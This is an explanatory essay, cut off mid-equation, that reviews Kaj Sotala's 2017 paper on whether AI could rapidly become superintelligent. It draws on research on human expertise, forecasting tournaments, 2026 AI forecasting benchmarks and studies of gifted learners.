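# Kaj Sotala on how feasible the rapid development of superintelligence is

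## Sotala's two questions and the research on human expertise

Takeoff is the passage of AI from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A takeoff is fast if it leaves people little time to react, which is why its speed matters for safety. If AI systems improve gradually over decades, people can watch each generation fail in small ways and change the designs or the laws before the next one arrives. But precautions have to work the first time if a system can go from ordinary ability to the power to take control of the world before anyone responds. Writers have long disagreed about which to expect, most famously the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson.

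In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala used psychology to address two questions. How much more capable than humans can AI become? And how easily, in terms of time and resources, could it acquire superhuman capability? The paper appeared in the physics journal *Physica Scripta* while Sotala was at the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), a group concerned with the worst outcomes of new technology. He concludes that prediction has real limits, but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, and that nobody can rule out this happening in a fairly short time.

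Sotala's preprint of September 2016, under the same title, made the bolder claim that AI systems might plausibly become major or even dominant actors within "days or weeks". The revised manuscript gives no such timescale. To defend its more modest thesis, he only has to show that the known obstacles do not rule out a fast takeoff, not that one is likely.

### Capability as prediction

Sotala bases his concept of capability on work by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In 2007 they collected 70 definitions of intelligence from psychologists, dictionaries, professional groups and other AI researchers, and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Other definitions list abilities such as reasoning, planning and quick learning. Legg and Hutter treat these only as ways to achieve goals, so an unusual mind that lacked some of them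 could still be highly intelligent.

They also gave the definition a mathematical form. An agent and an environment interact in steps, and at each step the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward. The agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ, so simple environments weigh more than complicated ones.

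Sotala reads this as a problem of learning and prediction. An agent in an unfamiliar world must learn which of its actions bring reward, and if it needs many observations to do so, it goes without reward in the meantime. He therefore defines capability as the ability to learn from few observations which actions best further one's goals. He also assumes that human expertise is this same ability within a single field, which lets him use the psychology of experts as evidence about machines.

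Sotala's definition leaves out much that affects takeoff. Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: one that thinks faster than people, one made of many smaller minds working together, and one that is better in quality. Sotala places his own concept under the third kind. In his sense, a thousand copies of a competent engineer, each working at fifty times human speed, would be no more capable than one engineer at ordinary speed, though they could clearly change the world sooner. The definition also doesn't cover money, machinery or access, without which an agent that knows the best action may be unable to take it. Sotala does not keep strictly to this definition, since he later counts parallel streams of attention and quick reactions among the advantages of AI.

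### How experts decide

Sotala writes that the ideal starting point would be a precise theory from AI research of how minds acquire capabilities, but the field had none. He turns instead to studies of human experts. He takes from these studies that expertise consists of having the right mental representations, which are structures in a person's mind that let them recognize what a situation means, what to expect and what to do. A novice has to reason through the options and often still does badly, because they do not know which facts matter.

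The model Sotala relies on most is the psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision-making. A fire commander who arrives at a burning garage and recognises a typical garage fire also knows which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what to expect next (so that a surprise stands out) and how to respond. In the easy case, the commander responds in the usual way. In an unfamiliar situation, the expert may have to mentally simulate how things reached this point and what different actions would do. A firefighter planning a difficult rescue might imagine attaching the harness at one place and then at another, and consider whether the force would injure the person.

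Sotala's main illustration is a lieutenant who led a crew into an ordinary one-storey house with a fire in the kitchen. They sprayed the fire with little effect. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. As soon as they had left, the floor where they had been standing collapsed into a burning basement. He had not suspected that the house had a basement, and at first he put his decision down to extrasensory perception. A later interview showed that he had instead been reacting to cues from the fire. The room was much too hot for a small kitchen fire, the fire was too quiet to be that hot, and water had less effect than it should have. He knew kitchen fires well enough to feel that this one was not normal, even though he did not know what was happening.

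This story is one man's reconstruction after the event, and Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein warn in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that researchers cannot expect decision makers to explain accurately why they decided as they did. They also describe a better-checked case, in which nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but could not at first say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a set of cues. Some of these were absent from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, which then went into a training programme for newcomers. The nurses' representation thus had contents that other people could write down, test and teach.

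Their account of Klein's fieldwork also differs from Sotala's summary in a way that affects the rest of his argument. Klein and two colleagues had expected fire commanders to compare two options, but the commanders usually came up with only one. They mentally simulated that option to see whether it would work in the fire before them, fixed any flaw they found, and moved on to the next most plausible option only if they could not fix it. So experts also use simulation to check a first idea in situations they partly recognise, and commanders with a decade of experience did this routinely. Sotala brings in simulation mainly for unfamiliar situations and later treats it separately from pattern recognition, although the two are hard to separate in the fieldwork.

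### Why practice needs feedback

People build representations by trying something, seeing what happens and forming an expectation for next time. Without feedback, they can repeat the same mistakes for years and believe they are improving. Sotala's evidence comes from a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors do well. Clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers do badly. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day, uses the same criteria and soon learns whether the forecast was right. An intelligence analyst gets a different problem each time and may never learn whether the analysis was right.

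Sotala's paper lists only the professions on which there is agreement, which makes the division between them look clearer than it is. Kahneman and Klein point out that nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, and they think such mixed results are the norm. An auditor may be expert with accounts receivable but poor at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Whether a field has real experts is often the wrong question, for people and presumably for machines too, because the answer changes from task to task.

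Kahneman and Klein wrote their article to find out how far they disagreed. Klein had spent his career studying the successes of expert intuition, while Kahneman had studied its failures. Kahneman's doubts went back to the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt certain he could predict how each would do, but the training school's results showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. The two ended up agreeing on most of the important points. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust if the field has high validity, meaning that observable cues are stably related to later events or to the results of actions, and if the person has had a proper chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

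Firefighting and medicine have fairly high validity by this standard, while long-term political forecasts and predictions of individual share prices have practically none. A field with high validity can still involve luck. Good poker players lose some hands, but better play still improves results over time. Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. They describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, and his hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

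For the claim that practice helps more where a field is more predictable, Sotala cites Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (2014). This meta-analysis combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants. The question was how much of the difference in performance between people goes with differences in accumulated deliberate practice, meaning structured activity designed to improve performance. Across all fields the average correlation was 0.35, which corresponds to 12% of the variance. The fields differed widely:

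| Field | Variance explained by practice | Effect sizes | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 11 | 1,291 |
| Music | 21% | 28 | 1,259 |
| Sports | 18% | 60 | 2,633 |
| Education | 4% | 51 | 5,631 |
| Professions | under 1% | 7 | 321 |

When Macnamara and colleagues sorted activities by predictability instead, practice explained 24% of the variance in performance for highly predictable activities such as running, 12% for moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. These are the originally published figures, and the three psychologists published a correction in July 2018, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight.

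The result is in the direction Sotala reports, but it supports him less directly than it seems to. Macnamara and colleagues rated an activity as unpredictable if the surroundings could change while the person was planning and acting, and if many actions were possible. Validity in Kahneman and Klein's sense depends instead on how reliable the cues are. A house fire changes by the minute, but its cues are reliable enough for a lieutenant to learn when to feel uneasy. The figure for professions, the group closest to the work that a superintelligence would take over, comes from only seven effect sizes. Practice can also be useful even when the percentage is low, because the percentage measures only how much of the difference in performance between people is explained by their hours of practice. One would expect it to be low if nearly everyone in a study had already practised a lot.

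### From experts to machines

Sotala extends the research on human expertise to AI on the grounds that neither people nor machines can reach intelligent conclusions by calculating every possibility, so both must find regularities and exploit them. He holds that experts learn the smallest set of cues they need to decide how to act, and that machine learning has the same aim. In older systems, engineers chose by hand which features of the data to use. Deep learning systems discover such features largely by themselves, and he considers this a major reason for their success. He finds another parallel in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to estimate how valuable a state of the world is and then acts to bring that state about. Similarly, a diver can learn what a good dive feels like and steer towards that feeling.

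In the preprint, Sotala saw strong reason to expect AI systems to develop roughly human-like representations, on the ground that an expert's representations are in a sense the optimal solution to the problem. The revised paper is more cautious. It calls the structures in AI systems "models" to distinguish them from human representations. Sotala grants that the models of the day were much more limited than human representations and that future ones may differ in various respects, and he expects only some of them to resemble ours. His argument rests on the claim that roughly human-like models would already be enough for superhuman capability, so any better kind of model would be a bonus.

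He also writes that there have been "no serious alternative accounts" of how expertise might work, which is too strong as a description of the field. Kahneman and Klein list four models of how people decide in field settings besides Klein's own, including image theory and the cognitive continuum model. Sotala himself mentions in a footnote the philosopher Edouard Machery's hypothesis that human mental representations consist of many different kinds of structures used for different purposes.

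Researchers disagree sharply about where expertise comes from. In 1993 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues reported that the best violinists in their study had averaged more than 10,000 hours of practice by the age of 20, against about 4,600 for the least accomplished group. They argued that practice could explain exceptional performance without any appeal to scarce innate talent. The 2014 meta-analysis challenged that view. Ericsson and Harwell, in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019), replied that it had included activities merely "interpretable" as deliberate practice. Ericsson, in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (2020), reported that under stricter criteria, and after a correction for measurement error, practice accounted for more than half of the variance in performance. Hambrick,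 Macnamara and Oswald, in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020), reviewed five meta-analyses and concluded that practice is important but usually explains less than half of the variance. Practice may not explain differences among top performers at all. Macnamara and Maitra, in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (2019), cite an earlier finding that accumulated practice did not reliably distinguish elite athletes from one another.

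Sotala's argument does not depend heavily on this dispute, because both camps could accept that experts have better representations than novices and still disagree about how much of the difference comes from practice. Even Kahneman, a sceptic about intuition, joins Klein in endorsing Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Sotala sets aside the talent question in another footnote, noting that Ericsson himself limited deliberate practice to fields with objective measures and active competition, which excludes management, teaching and engineering. That is fair, but it creates a problem for Sotala, because much of the best evidence about how representations grow comes from chess and music, where, on his own reading, general intelligence matters least in the end. For less structured work, he relies on evidence from people such as Klein's commanders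 and the neonatal nurses.

Older evidence conflicts with the idea that experts use the smallest sufficient set of cues. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professional judgment with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, and there was no difference in 65. People usually find a simple, valid cue when one exists, but a statistical rule is more likely to detect weak cues, and it applies them consistently. Sotala says that a system gains nothing from more data than the correct decision requires, which is true almost by definition. But in a noisy field the correct decision never becomes clear, and each additional weak cue may add a little accuracy. In such fields, experts' reliance on few cues looks more like a result of limited human attention than an optimal solution, and machines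 might outperform them by using more cues.

This weakens the analogy more than it weakens the conclusion. A study from the same literature, which Sotala does not cite, supports his claim about human-like models better than most of what he does cite. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported a study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician he fitted a simple formula that imitated how that clinician weighed the test's 11 scales. On new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It was more accurate only because it was consistent, while the clinician, who had all the same knowledge, tended to judge the same case differently on different days.

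A machine that understands a problem only as well as a human does can thus outperform the human it copied. But Goldberg's task was narrow. The test had already reduced each patient to 11 numbers, whereas the lieutenant had to notice for himself that a room was too quiet. Removing inconsistency also cannot add information that the cues do not contain. Kahneman and Klein observe that in fields of low validity, the algorithms that beat people still achieve only limited accuracy.

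## How much better than people AI could predict

If capability is the ability to predict which actions will work, an unpredictable world limits what capability can achieve. Sotala takes this objection from Anderson (2010) and the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2016). Lawrence argues that prediction errors build up the further ahead anyone looks, until extra computing power stops helping because "uncertainty dominates". He thinks there is probably a limit on how intelligent anything can be, just as there is a limit on how precisely engineers can machine a part.

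The weather is the standard example. Meteorologists have few measurements compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and any error in those measurements grows. Suppose, for illustration, that errors double every two days. An initial error ε then becomes

ε · 2^(t/2)

after t days. A forecaster with measurements 1,000 times more precise starts with an error 1,000 times smaller. But ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so the whole advantage is gone after about 20 days. Measurements a million times more precise would buy only about 40 days. A superintelligence might build a better model of the atmosphere than meteorologists have, but thinking harder cannot supply measurements that nobody took.

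Sotala accepts that such limits exist. He replies that the existence of a limit doesn't mean that humans are close to it, or that AI would take long to go from below human ability to above it. This is correct, but it leaves open how far above human ability the limits are. In the preprint, Sotala made the stronger claim that in practice these limits hardly restrict how capable AI could become. He dropped that claim from the revised manuscript, where his argument does not need it.

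He also argues that a capable agent doesn't need a plan that covers every contingency. Expert players of most games cannot work out a winning strategy from the first move, but they beat novices by responding better as the game develops. In the weather example, fresh measurements each morning would replace the accumulated errors with small new ones, so a forecaster who can revise only has to be right until the next revision. Revising helps less with actions that take years to show results or that nobody can undo.

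### The Good Judgment Project

Sotala's main evidence that most people fall well short of the limit comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile before 10 May 2014 and whether Robert Mugabe would cease to be president of Zimbabwe by 30 September 2011. The events were usually more than a month but less than a year ahead, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who had recruited thousands of volunteers online. Its most accurate participants, whom the project called superforecasters, had no particular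 expertise in the subject of most questions.

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for each possible outcome. Suppose someone gives an event an 80% chance of happening and a 20% chance of not happening. If it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 2, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5. Someone who always said 80% and was right 80% of the time would average 0.32.

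At the end of the first year, the superforecasters had a score of 0.25, against 0.37 for the other participants. A forecaster who always said 85%, and was right that often, would score about 0.25, while one who did the same at 75% would score about 0.37. But the project picked its superforecasters for their accuracy in that same year, so some of the gap must be luck. Their later scores would be a better test of their skill.

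Sotala reports that their score improved to 0.07 by the end of the second year, citing a 2014 article by Mellers and colleagues. That would match a forecaster who always said 96% and was right that often, which is remarkable for questions that the organisers had chosen to be uncertain. The fall from 0.25 to 0.07 may not all reflect a gain in skill, because scores also depend on how hard the year's questions are and how close to the deadline people forecast. Sotala gives no second-year score for the other participants, so readers can't tell how much of the fall they shared.

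A different comparison supports him better. The superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. This suggests the others were making avoidable mistakes, but it is little evidence about limits set by chaos. If errors about politics doubled every two days, they would double a hundred times in 200 days, so predicting that much further ahead would require information about 10^30 times more precise. The superforecasters obviously didn't have that. So chaos like that in the weather example did not hold the other participants back at 100 days, though some limit may have held the superforecasters back at 300.

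Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting*, Sotala's main source on the tournament, that accuracy falls towards chance for events three to five years away. Results from questions that look less than a year ahead can't establish whether this is because the events are unpredictable or because the forecasters are limited. Kahneman and Klein concluded that predicting long-term political events was "simply impossible", because experts in an earlier study by Tetlock did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Sotala disputes their inference that no forecaster could succeed because people failed.

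Sotala also writes that superforecasters outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. He acknowledges in a footnote that the evidence is thin. A participant in the project told the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius that superforecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst. The intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied this claim, and Tetlock has said he believes it. Even if the claim is true, it compares the best of several thousand volunteers with an average professional, so it cannot show that the best analysts were worse.

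### Larger simulations and parallel attention

Sotala wants to know what the superforecasters did differently, because an AI might do more of it. His example is Bill Flack, who had to estimate how likely investigators were to find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Flack first asked whether polonium could still be detectable after several years, and read about the testing until he was satisfied it could. Then he listed the ways it might have got there. Israel or a Palestinian enemy might have poisoned Arafat, or someone might have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. For each possibility he asked what else would have to be true. Israel, for instance, would have needed polonium, a way to administer it and the willingness to take the risk.

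An AI could follow the same procedure on a larger scale. Klein found that people's mental simulations tend to involve only about three causal factors and six transitions between states, and he suspected that limited working memory was the reason. Superforecasters discussed many more than three factors but apparently could not combine them in an explicit model. One, asked whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production in November 2014, weighed the kingdom's large reserves against its need for social spending and concluded that the question "felt no-ish, 80%". He was right. Sotala suggests that an AI could instead build a model with explicit rules, which it could inspect and correct when a forecast failed. Computer models already handle thousands or tens of thousands of variables, although combining very different kinds of knowledge in one simulation would probably take much more memory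 and computing power.

Klein's story of the Polish economy shows how well a small model can predict and how it might be improved. When Poland decided to move from socialism to a market economy, a professor simulated the consequences using inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. He was right in many respects. Less sophisticated experts could name only inflation and unemployment, and they mostly followed their ideology instead of simulating anything. The professor's main mistake was to believe the government's promise to close unproductive plants ruthlessly, when in practice it was more cautious. Sotala proposes adding the government's caution as another variable, which might make the next model considerably more accurate.

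That is easy to propose once the outcome is known. Beforehand, the professor could have added dozens of plausible variables, most of them irrelevant. The story also fits poorly with the claim that size matters. Sotala infers from it, and from the superforecasters' longer horizon, that a few more variables can bring large gains, but he also says that the superforecasters probably did not consider vastly more factors than other people. A simpler explanation is that the superforecasters chose better factors and weighed them more carefully. If so, an AI gains less from holding a thousand factors in memory than from knowing which four matter, and that depends on what it has learned.

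Sotala also expects an AI to gain from attending to several things at once. A person who stops to study polonium testing may lose sight of the main question, or spend too long on a detail. An AI could give each line of inquiry to a separate process while another process kept track of the whole. The nearest human evidence is that teams forecast better than individuals with comparable training, by 0.05 to 0.10 Brier points in the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. Sotala thinks copies of an AI could gain more, because people in a team each have to read much of the same material and can share what they learn only as fast as they write and read. But team members also catch one another's errors and bring different backgrounds, and identical copies would do less well at both.

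To show how parallel attention might work, Sotala adapts LIDA, an AI architecture modelled on a theory of human consciousness. In LIDA, small programs compete to direct attention to some part of the current situation. The winners' information goes to the rest of the system, which chooses a single action. Sotala imagines relaxing the competition so that every strong enough group of programs starts its own stream of attention. For the Saudi question, one stream might analyze the kingdom's finances and another the oil price. Each would store its results in a shared memory, and a supervising stream would divide resources between them. He offers this as an illustration and doesn't claim an AI would have to work this way.

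### Fields that become easier to predict

A larger simulation is useless if nothing in a field is predictable, but Sotala argues that a field's validity (how reliable its cues are) depends partly on the observer. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork and intuition until modern meteorology made it a field where experts do well. Other fields that seem unpredictable today might become predictable to a more capable observer.

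Weather forecasts improved because meteorologists learned which regularities to use and got more observations from balloons and satellites, not because the atmosphere became more regular. A very intelligent newcomer could perhaps have found the theory faster, but would still have had to wait for the instruments. This improvement is also no reason to think that every unpredictable field could become predictable. Some fields may have cues that nobody has noticed, while others, such as forecasting the weather two months ahead, may depend on cues far too faint for anyone to measure.

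Sotala suggests that the behaviour of individual people could become more predictable. He cites research from 2013 in which a statistical model predicted private traits from the pages people had "liked" on Facebook. Men who liked a page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps", for example, were more likely to be heterosexual, a pattern no human expert would have guessed. Research from 2015 found that personality profiles based on likes were slightly more accurate than profiles made by people's friends. He expects a more sophisticated system could do better with the same data.

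However, these results are about personality traits, which describe how someone tends to behave on average. Sotala's definition of capability requires predicting specific actions, such as whether a particular official will accept a bribe next week. A personality profile doesn't predict that, because the official's decision depends on circumstances that no list of likes contains.

A different problem is Nassim Taleb's argument that rare events nobody anticipates, which he calls "black swans", drive much of history. Sotala answers, following Tetlock and Gardner, that the consequences of such an event may be much easier to predict than the event itself. Superforecasters have shown no ability to foresee attacks like those of 11 September 2001, but afterwards they could have predicted whether the United States would threaten military action if the Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden,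 and whether the Taliban would comply. This is plausible for the weeks after the attacks, but the tournament began ten years later, so their ability to do so was not measured. The example also covers only the first consequences, and few people would say that the course of the war that followed was easy to predict.

### AI forecasters in 2026

When Sotala wrote, he could only argue from human forecasters to future machines, but researchers can now compare the two. According to the research group Epoch AI, ForecastBench tests AI systems on the probabilities they give for events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so no system can have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, and others are about figures in databases, such as the value of an economic statistic on a certain date. The benchmark now uses a Brier Index adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.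 The index runs from 0 to 100%, higher is better, and an uninformed guess gets 50%, so its figures are not comparable with the Good Judgment Project's.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in late 2026. In April 2026 superforecasters still led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that July that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events.

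One weakness of the comparison is that the Forecasting Research Institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and uses a statistical method to extend the comparison to later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a race against a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute agrees that the method becomes less reliable with time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

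Another difficulty is that forecasters can see the current market price on the market questions and copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether anyone had improved on that price. As of 11 August 2026, 442 forecasters had done worse than the price, and none of the 527 on the benchmark had demonstrably done better, after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Parity on these questions therefore shows that AI uses the information in a market about as well as the best people do, not that it predicts better than the market.

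Tournaments with live human opponents avoid the problem of the old baseline. The forecasting platform Metaculus sets a team of professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores, where 0 means a draw and a negative number means that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead |
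|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He withdrew that judgment in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but the public standings support his new view, since a bot led the Metaculus Cup, another of the platform's tournaments, on 20 August 2026.

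In about a year, AI has gone from clearly worse than the best human forecasters to level with them. This shows that political judgment is not beyond machines, and it fits Sotala's view that human ability is no natural stopping point. But his thesis is that AI could do substantially better than people, and a tie doesn't show whether AI will keep improving past the best forecasters or is approaching a limit that they had nearly reached. Results from the same tournaments over the next few years should help show which is true.

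The new systems also resemble Sotala's sketch of parallel attention. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for information on them, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh the reasoning. Torchcast, whose entries lead the benchmark's preliminary ranking on database questions, uses multiple agents. We can't tell from these rankings how much accuracy comes from dividing the work, because the systems also differ in their models and data. Adding more forecasters does not by itself improve accuracy. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best. But those bots worked separately and varied widely in quality, whereas Sotala's streams would share what they found as they worked.

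The tournaments are better evidence than Facebook likes of how well AI can predict human behaviour, because many of their questions depend on what people decide. One Metaculus question asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. AI can now forecast what governments and companies will do about as well as the best people can. The tournaments do not test whether it can predict what a private individual will do, since there is usually no news coverage or market price for such a person.

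Most of their questions also don't test capability in Sotala's sense. To choose an action, an agent has to know what would happen with and without it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) holds that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions, but it lists conditional forecasts among the open problems, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These are hard to score because we only see what happens after one of the two election results. Even an accurate conditional forecast may mislead an agent. A crash might be more likely after a Democratic victory only because a weakening economy causes both, and then changing the election result would not prevent the crash.

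## How quickly AI could learn

Sotala's second question was how easily AI could acquire superhuman capability, which depends largely on how fast it could learn. He argues that AI could learn much faster than people, both by taking less time, since a computer can work through many examples at once, and by needing fewer examples. Needing fewer examples matters more to his argument because he defines capability as learning from few observations, and because a system that needs little data can adapt quickly to a new situation.

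### Why some people learn faster

People differ widely in how much they learn from the same experience. Some notice patterns sooner and keep improving after others have stopped. Cognitive ability predicts school results, job performance and how much people gain from experience at work. Child prodigies perform like adult professionals before adolescence, despite having had far less time to practise.

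Psychologists do not agree on why people differ in cognitive ability, but Sotala points to research linking the differences to working memory (how much a person can hold in mind at once), attention control and long-term memory. Prodigies tend to have high IQs, exceptional working memories and unusual attention to detail. He also cites McPherson and Renwick's 2001 study of children learning musical instruments. Some children made far fewer errors the second time they played a piece, apparently because they remembered their mistakes. Slower learners seemed either not to notice their mistakes or to forget them.

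Sotala thinks it at least plausible that theory and in-house experiments could improve the AI counterparts of these abilities, whatever they are. An AI might then learn from vast datasets, as deep learning systems already did, and also from smaller ones than a human would need. This step has little evidence behind it, because he does not identify the counterparts. He notes that human working memory is not like computer memory. Adding memory chips to a simulated brain would not let it hold more in mind, since differences in people's working memory may come from how well they separate relevant information from irrelevant.

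The music study also suggests that relevant knowledge can speed up learning. Children who already played one instrument learned a second one more quickly, and McPherson and Renwick thought this was partly because they could read notation without effort. Their memory may have been no better than the other children's.

### The precocious-youth study

Sotala argues that extra ability keeps helping near the top of the human range, which gives him more reason to expect much from going beyond it. His main evidence is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971 and which follows more than 5,000 talented people through their lives. It found most of them by having children of about 12 or 13 take the SAT, a college entrance test meant for students four or five years older (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006, *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After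 35 Years*). Ordinary school tests are too easy to distinguish very able children from one another, but the SAT spread them out. IQs in the top 1% range from about 137 to beyond 200.

More than 20 years later, researchers compared the bottom and top quarters of the most able 1%. The bottom quarter had averaged 455 on the mathematics test at age 12, and the top quarter 620. A separate group had scored at least 700, which about one child in 10,000 can do.

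| Group | Doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Top quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| One in 10,000 in mathematics | about 50% | not comparable | 19% |

About 1% of Americans earn a doctorate, and about 1% of adults hold a patent. The table contradicts the popular idea that more ability makes no difference beyond a certain threshold. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report similar findings when researchers control for education and the calibre of the university, which suggests that the pattern isn't simply a result of high scorers getting into better universities. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that the pattern also holds in random samples of gifted people, so it is not limited to families who volunteered for a talent search.

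The jump to 19% is less straightforward. That figure covers only those who qualified on mathematics. It falls to 14.5% for the whole one-in-10,000 group, which includes those who qualified on verbal scores. In the mathematics group, 20.1% of the men but only 9.1% of the women held patents, which implies that about nine in ten were men. Men made up about 63% of the two older cohorts from which the quarters came. With that mix, the mathematics group's figure would be about 16%, still roughly double the top quarter's. Career matters too, since 26.6% of a comparison group of science and engineering graduate students at leading universities held patents, more than in the group with one-in-10,000 childhood scores.

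Doctorates and patents are also only indirect evidence about learning. Lubinski and Benbow give a more direct comparison, which Sotala does not use. Children who score 500 or more before age 13 can learn a full high school course in three weeks at a summer programme. Those who score 700 or more can learn at least twice as much in the same time.

A twofold difference is large in a classroom but small compared with what people usually imagine of a superintelligence. The larger ratios in the table don't measure how much better anyone thinks, since top universities have few permanent posts and a slight advantage may decide who gets one. Test scores also have no natural zero, so they can't be extrapolated to a mind ten times as able. All these people have brains of the same basic design, and those with better working memories may have other advantages that help them learn. So the study is good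 evidence that greater intelligence still helps even among the most able people, but it cannot show how much it would help a different kind of mind.

### Is the human level a natural limit?

Sotala argues that biology limits human intelligence. The width of the birth canal limits the size of the brain, which also uses a great deal of energy. Neurons send signals slowly, and their ion channels are unreliable. As a brain grows, wiring takes up more of its volume. These limits are unrelated to how useful further intelligence would be, so he thinks it would be odd if the benefits of intelligence began to fall off sharply at exactly the level where human biology stopped.

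This is a good argument against a sudden limit at the human level. But Sotala concedes that returns may have been diminishing all along, while remaining large enough for evolution to keep increasing intelligence. In that case there is no coincidence to explain, because evolution would stop when the benefit of a little more intelligence no longer outweighed the extra food and more dangerous births it required. Machines have different constraints and could go further, but how much they gained would depend on how quickly the returns diminish. If each doubling of a brain's resources added the same fixed amount to its ability to learn, a machine with 100 times the resources would be ahead by less than seven times that amount.

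At least one item on the list might also affect machines. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the network diameter of mammal brains, roughly the number of connections a signal must cross to get from one place to another, stays at about 2.6 while brain volume varies by four orders of magnitude. Larger brains manage this by having more connections per neuron. In a randomly wired network, the connections per neuron needed to keep the diameter at 2.6 grow roughly as

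k ∝ n^(1/2.6)

where n is the number of neurons. A network with 100 times the neurons would need about six times as many connections for each, and so nearly 600 times as many in total. That makes growth expensive without stopping it. Hibbard presents it only as a difficulty that would arise if mammal brains are a guide to how intelligence works, and engineers may find designs that avoid it.

### Knowledge as a bottleneck

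Hibbard's main objection to a fast takeoff, which follows the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, is that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing resources, and gaining knowledge takes time because it requires interaction with the world. He also expects the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and to use them fairly efficiently, so he sees little room for a sudden increase in either resources or efficiency. He still expects the first few systems to earn money, use it to become more intelligent and pull ahead of later ones, but slowly enough for governments to notice.

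Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. He begins with Bostrom's equation for the growth of intelligence I:

dI/dt = O / R

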